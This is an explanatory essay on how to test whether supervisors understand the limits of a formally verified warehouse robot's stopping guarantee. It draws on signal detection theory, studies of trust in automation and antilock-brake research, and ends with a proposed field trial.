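Independent checkers can find out what a guarantee covers, but not what the warehouse supervisor thinks it covers. A company that has paid for a clearer manual, sticker or alarm needs a way to tell whether it worked.

Asking people whether they understand a guarantee is easy but reveals very little about whether they do. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through either a human adviser or one of three versions of a computer program. People who read about a mathematical proof that the program worked correctly felt they had a clearer idea of the program than people who read nothing about its quality (3.3 against 2.95 on a five-point scale). But the researchers didn't check whether these ideas were right, and they acknowledge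 that they hadn't explained formal verification at length. Mentioning a proof may have made people feel they understood the program without much improving their understanding.

### What each test can show

Other tests come closer to what a supervisor has to do, but a good result on any of them leaves something open.

| Test | Example for the warehouse robot | What a good result does not prove |
|---|---|---|
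| Recall | "What does the theorem assume about the brakes?" | That the person can use the words they repeat |
| True-or-false questions | "The robot will stop for someone who steps in front of it." | That the person knew the answer and didn't guess |
| Prediction in new cases | "Tomorrow's loads will weaken the brakes. What changes?" | That the person would think of this without a prompt |
| Confidence compared with accuracy | "How sure are you of that answer?" | That the person knows much |
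| Reliance in a simulator | The floor gets wet during a simulated shift | That the person would react the same way on a dull afternoon, with no test in sight |
| Retention | The same kinds of question six months later | That the person would act on what they remember |

Tests of recall can make people look much more competent than they are. Siu and colleagues describe a study by Bollin and colleagues of students taking a course on formal specification. The students were right about the symbols of the Z notation 89% of the time, but about incomplete descriptions of operations only 63% of the time.

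True-or-false questions are quick to score but easy to guess. Musale and Lee used three of them to decide who understood trusted hardware, and someone who guesses gets all three right one time in eight. McCall and colleagues used ten in their first survey, on which a guesser gets eight or more right only about 5% of the time. They warn that people may still have read a statement differently than the researchers intended.

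A test score may also reflect help the person had. In an experiment that Carreira describes, 14 master's students wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, both with and without ChatGPT. All 14 passed with ChatGPT and five without it. One student wrote no code without ChatGPT and a nearly perfect solution with it, but had little confidence in that solution. Testing people with an assistant is reasonable if they will have the same one at work, but a supervisor whose robot is skidding has no time to consult it. In online surveys, researchers may not be able to tell whether participants had help. McCall and colleagues collected answers in early 2024, when language models were much weaker, and even then couldn't rule out that some participants had used them.

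Confidence ratings are useful only when compared with accuracy. People's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, they are right on 90% of the answers they call 90% certain. But someone who knows nothing can also be perfectly calibrated by guessing on every true-or-false question, rating each answer 50% certain, and getting half of them right.

It also matters what the confidence is based on. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into a formal language, checks them, and translates each step back into ordinary words. When the system marked a proof the students had doubted as verified, their confidence rose gradually, as they checked that each step still meant what they had intended. Checking this is good practice, since the translation might have been wrong. However, some students seemed to trust the word "verified", and a single confidence rating at the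 end would not have distinguished them from the careful ones.

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) compares a new way of explaining warnings about possible security flaws with another. With the new explanations, people proposed correct repairs about twice as often, but their verdicts on the warnings were no more accurate. They had 15 minutes and took about three and a half minutes per warning, so most reached only two or three verdicts. With so few verdicts, the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement in accuracy, so it doesn't show that there was none.

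### Questions about what is not covered

Suppose two groups of supervisors each judge 100 situations that the stopping theorem covers and 100 that it doesn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered cases they call covered | 90% | 70% |
| Uncovered cases they call covered | 60% | 20% |
| Correct answers overall | 65% | 75% |

If the test included only covered cases, group A would score higher, 90% to 70%. Its members readily answer "covered", which helps them on those cases but makes them wrong about most of the uncovered ones.

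Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that each case gives a person an impression of how likely it is to be covered, and that the person says "covered" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Impressions of covered cases follow one bell curve, and impressions of uncovered cases follow another of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"):

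d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of covered cases that people call covered, and F is the share of uncovered cases that they call covered. The function z turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell covered cases from uncovered ones.

Response bias is a general readiness to give one answer, whatever the case. A common measure of it is

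c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the curves and negative when people lean towards "covered".

For group A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and c is −0.77. For group B, d′ is 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.37 (calculated from unrounded values) and c is 0.16. Group B separates the cases better and is slightly cautious. If it relaxed its criterion enough to accept 90% of covered cases, as group A does, it would wrongly accept about 47% of uncovered ones, compared with group A's 60%.

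Overall accuracy can also favour the wrong group, because uncovered cases are usually rare at work. Out of 1,000 situations, perhaps 50 are uncovered. Group A would then wrongly rely on the robot 30 times and needlessly doubt it 95 times, so it would be right 87.5% of the time. Group B would wrongly rely on the robot 10 times and needlessly doubt it 285 times, so it would be right only 70.5% of the time. Group B's caution is still better if one wrongful reliance is worse than nine and a half needless checks. That is surely true if a check is a glance at the floor and a wrongful reliance could cause a collision, but it might not be if every check stopped the warehouse.

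With only five uncovered cases per person, one extra mistake can raise F from 20% to 40% and lower d′ by 0.59, more than the difference between the groups. Researchers therefore have to ask each person about many cases or compare groups instead of individuals.

*Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) tested several ways of explaining an AI system's answers. People accepted more of the answers, both right and wrong, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Only seeing arguments both for and against an answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the test had included only correct answers, the explanations that just made people accept more answers would have seemed to work.

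### What researchers have measured so far

Carreira describes a review of 114 studies on how to explain security to people, selected from a search in September 2025. Most consisted of a single session. The studies usually measured comprehension, and less often tested whether people who understood more also behaved differently. None dealt with formal verification or trusted hardware. Only 28% of the studies with participants had published their questions and procedures, so other researchers can't easily repeat the rest.

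An earlier version of *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) covered 97 papers and found only one that followed people over time. A single-session study can't show whether people still know a limit months later, when they need it. The review included only security research, so it leaves out studies of pilots and drivers, some of which followed people for weeks or years.

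Carreira's planned experiment on formally verified software would fill part of the gap. Each of its four explanations adds to the one before:

1. The software is formally verified.
2. It is "mathematically correct".
3. These particular components are verified, and these are the properties they have.
4. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the system, and the specification may not include every threat.

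The explanations would describe four products: a password manager, a messaging app, an AI financial assistant and an app for sharing medical data. For each product, participants would answer 10 to 12 true-or-false questions, some about what the proof establishes and some about what it doesn't. They would also say how willing they were to use the product, how safe it seemed, and what they thought the proof guaranteed.

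The questions would distinguish two kinds of over-attribution. People can extend a guarantee to unverified parts of the system, as when a supervisor assumes that the stopping theorem also covers the robot's lifting arm. They can also extend it to unproved properties, for example by assuming that the robot avoids moving people. The remedies differ, because a diagram of the verified parts could correct the first mistake but not the second.

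Asking both kinds of question would also show whether the fourth explanation informs people or only makes them suspicious. General suspicion would improve their answers about limits and worsen their answers about what the proof establishes. Some of the questions should concern limits that the explanation doesn't state, or people could do well just by remembering the text. Every participant would be told that the software is verified, so the experiment couldn't show how much the claim itself changes willingness or perceived safety.

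Carreira planned to collect data in July and August 2026 and to submit a paper in November or December. No results had appeared by early December.

### From belief to action

The experiment would measure people's willingness to use a system, but not whether they actually use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, explains why these can differ. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, which is an attitude. Trust shapes their intention to rely on the machine, and that intention may lead to action. Other factors, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill, also affect this process. For example, an operator may trust a machine and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

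Lee and See define misuse as relying on automation inappropriately after unknowingly violating one of its critical assumptions. Driving the warehouse robot at full speed over a wet floor fits this definition. The opposite error is disuse, in which people reject a machine that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

They also give three ways in which trust can match a machine's abilities. Calibration means the level of trust is right. Resolution means trust changes noticeably when the machine's abilities do, as a supervisor's trust should between a dry floor and a wet one. Specificity means trust applies to particular functions or moments. For example, a supervisor might trust the robot to stop for shelves but not for people. The survey question "how much do you trust the robot?" can't detect any of these, because the answer is one number for all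 floors and all obstacles.

Tausch and colleagues measured both trust and behaviour, asking how much of the imaginary inheritance people would invest with the program. The proof made no difference to trust. People invested an average of about €56,000 with the proven program and €52,000 with the one they knew nothing about, but the difference was not significant. The medians were further apart, at €65,000 and €50,000, and the researchers wonder whether the proof influenced people without their noticing. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the amounts varied greatly between people. Nobody could lose any money, and the researchers plan another study with real incentives.

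The imagined result of the investment mattered far more. People told that the adviser had made money rated its dependability 4.9 out of 7, while those told it had lost money rated it 3.4, even though the text partly credited the market for the gain or blamed it for the loss. A supervisor may likewise judge the robot by last week's deliveries, regardless of the manual's description of its brakes.

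### The dispute about antilock brakes

People who trust a safety device may also start taking more risks. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation and have argued at length about it in the case of antilock brakes, which keep a car's wheels from locking so that the driver can steer while braking hard.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, review the American evidence on antilock brakes. The brakes performed well on test tracks, except on loose gravel, where they lengthened stops by 27% on average. In an early analysis of crashes, cars with antilock brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road.

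One suggested explanation was that drivers with the new brakes drove faster. Smiley and Rochford tested this with 80 drivers on a closed course. Those who had heard about the benefits of antilock brakes and practised hard braking with them drove faster than the others. The researchers attributed the changes in behaviour more to knowing about the brakes than to the practice.

Mazzae and colleagues then lent cars to 12 commuters for two months, with the antilock brakes working in one month and disabled in the other. The brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance or any other measure. The researchers took the differences they found between younger and older drivers as a sign that their method worked, but a study with only 12 drivers can detect large differences between age groups and still miss a small effect of the brakes. The researchers hadn't mentioned antilock brakes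 when recruiting, so some of the drivers may never have thought about them.

In an earlier study, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, measured the speeds of passing cars and used their number plates to find out which had antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agency concluded that drivers don't adapt to the brakes in real traffic. That conclusion is too strong, because such a consistent difference could be a small real effect.

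A telephone survey suggests why an effect might be small. Many drivers didn't know what antilock brakes do, and 18% didn't know whether their own car had them. A protection can't lead people to take risks if they don't know about it. But some owners thought the brakes let them follow other cars more closely.

Taxi drivers, who know their cars well, provide evidence on the other side. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. The two groups crashed about equally often but had different kinds of crashes. The study's explanations include drivers paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. Researchers also observed 213 taxis in traffic near Oslo and found that those with antilock brakes drove no faster but followed the vehicle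 in front more closely. These drivers hadn't been assigned to their cars at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

The crash figures also changed. By 2000, an analysis of newer data associated antilock brakes with fewer crashes of most kinds, including cars running off the road, so there may be less for behavioural adaptation to explain. Most plausibly, some drivers adapt when they know about the brakes, by an amount that varies with the circumstances. A better explanation of a guarantee could therefore encourage risks that a vague one didn't, and a study that looked only at speed could miss them.

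### A trial with real supervisors

Nobody seems to have tested working operators on what a mathematical guarantee covers and then watched what they did when one of its assumptions failed. A warehouse company with many sites could run such a study as follows.

1. **Training.** The company divides 40 warehouses at random into two groups. Every supervisor receives a page stating what the stopping theorem covers, what it assumes and what it leaves out. In half of the warehouses, supervisors also watch a robot skid on a wet floor into a foam block. Whole warehouses receive the same training because colleagues talk to each other.
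2. **Judgement.** Before the training, just after it and three months later, supervisors judge 40 new situations and say how sure they are. Half are covered. The rest include failed assumptions, such as worn brakes, and dangers outside the specification, such as a worker who steps into the robot's path.
3. **Ordinary work.** The robots' logs and the cleaners' records show how often supervisors choose wet mode when the floor is wet, and how often they choose it when the floor is dry. Cameras show how close to moving robots people walk. Records from the month before the training provide a comparison.
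4. **A failed assumption.** On an unannounced day between the third and sixth months, the researchers wet an aisle that is closed to workers and put a foam shelf at the end. A separate emergency stop protects everyone if the supervisor leaves the robot in dry mode. On another day, the researchers polish the floor so that it looks wet but still gives full braking.

The polished floor corresponds to the covered cases in the signal detection example. A supervisor who slows the robot on both floors is merely cautious, while one who checks the surface and slows it only on the wet floor is using the guarantee correctly.

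The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used this kind of surprise when it told drivers on a test track that it was studying normal driving, then pushed a styrofoam car into their path after about 15 minutes. On dry pavement, only 32% of drivers triggered their antilock brakes, a result that no questionnaire about the brakes would have revealed. The others apparently didn't press the pedal hard enough.

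Forty warehouses with five supervisors each would be about enough for the study. Suppose 60% of supervisors slow the robot on the wet floor after reading the page, and 80% do after also seeing the skid. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need 82 people in each group if everyone acted independently, or about 98 if colleagues act slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05).

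Supervisors would have to agree in advance to unannounced tests, which would make them a little more alert than usual. Everyone in a warehouse should also face the wet floor on the same day, before people can warn each other. Six months is short compared with the years an operator may work before an assumption fails, so the company should repeat the test later with supervisors who haven't had any further training.

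The company could also use the results to decide what to fix. If supervisors can't tell covered situations from uncovered ones on paper, the explanation needs work. If they can, but still leave the robot in dry mode on the wet floor, the company would do better to spend its money on a switch on the mop-room door that changes the mode automatically.
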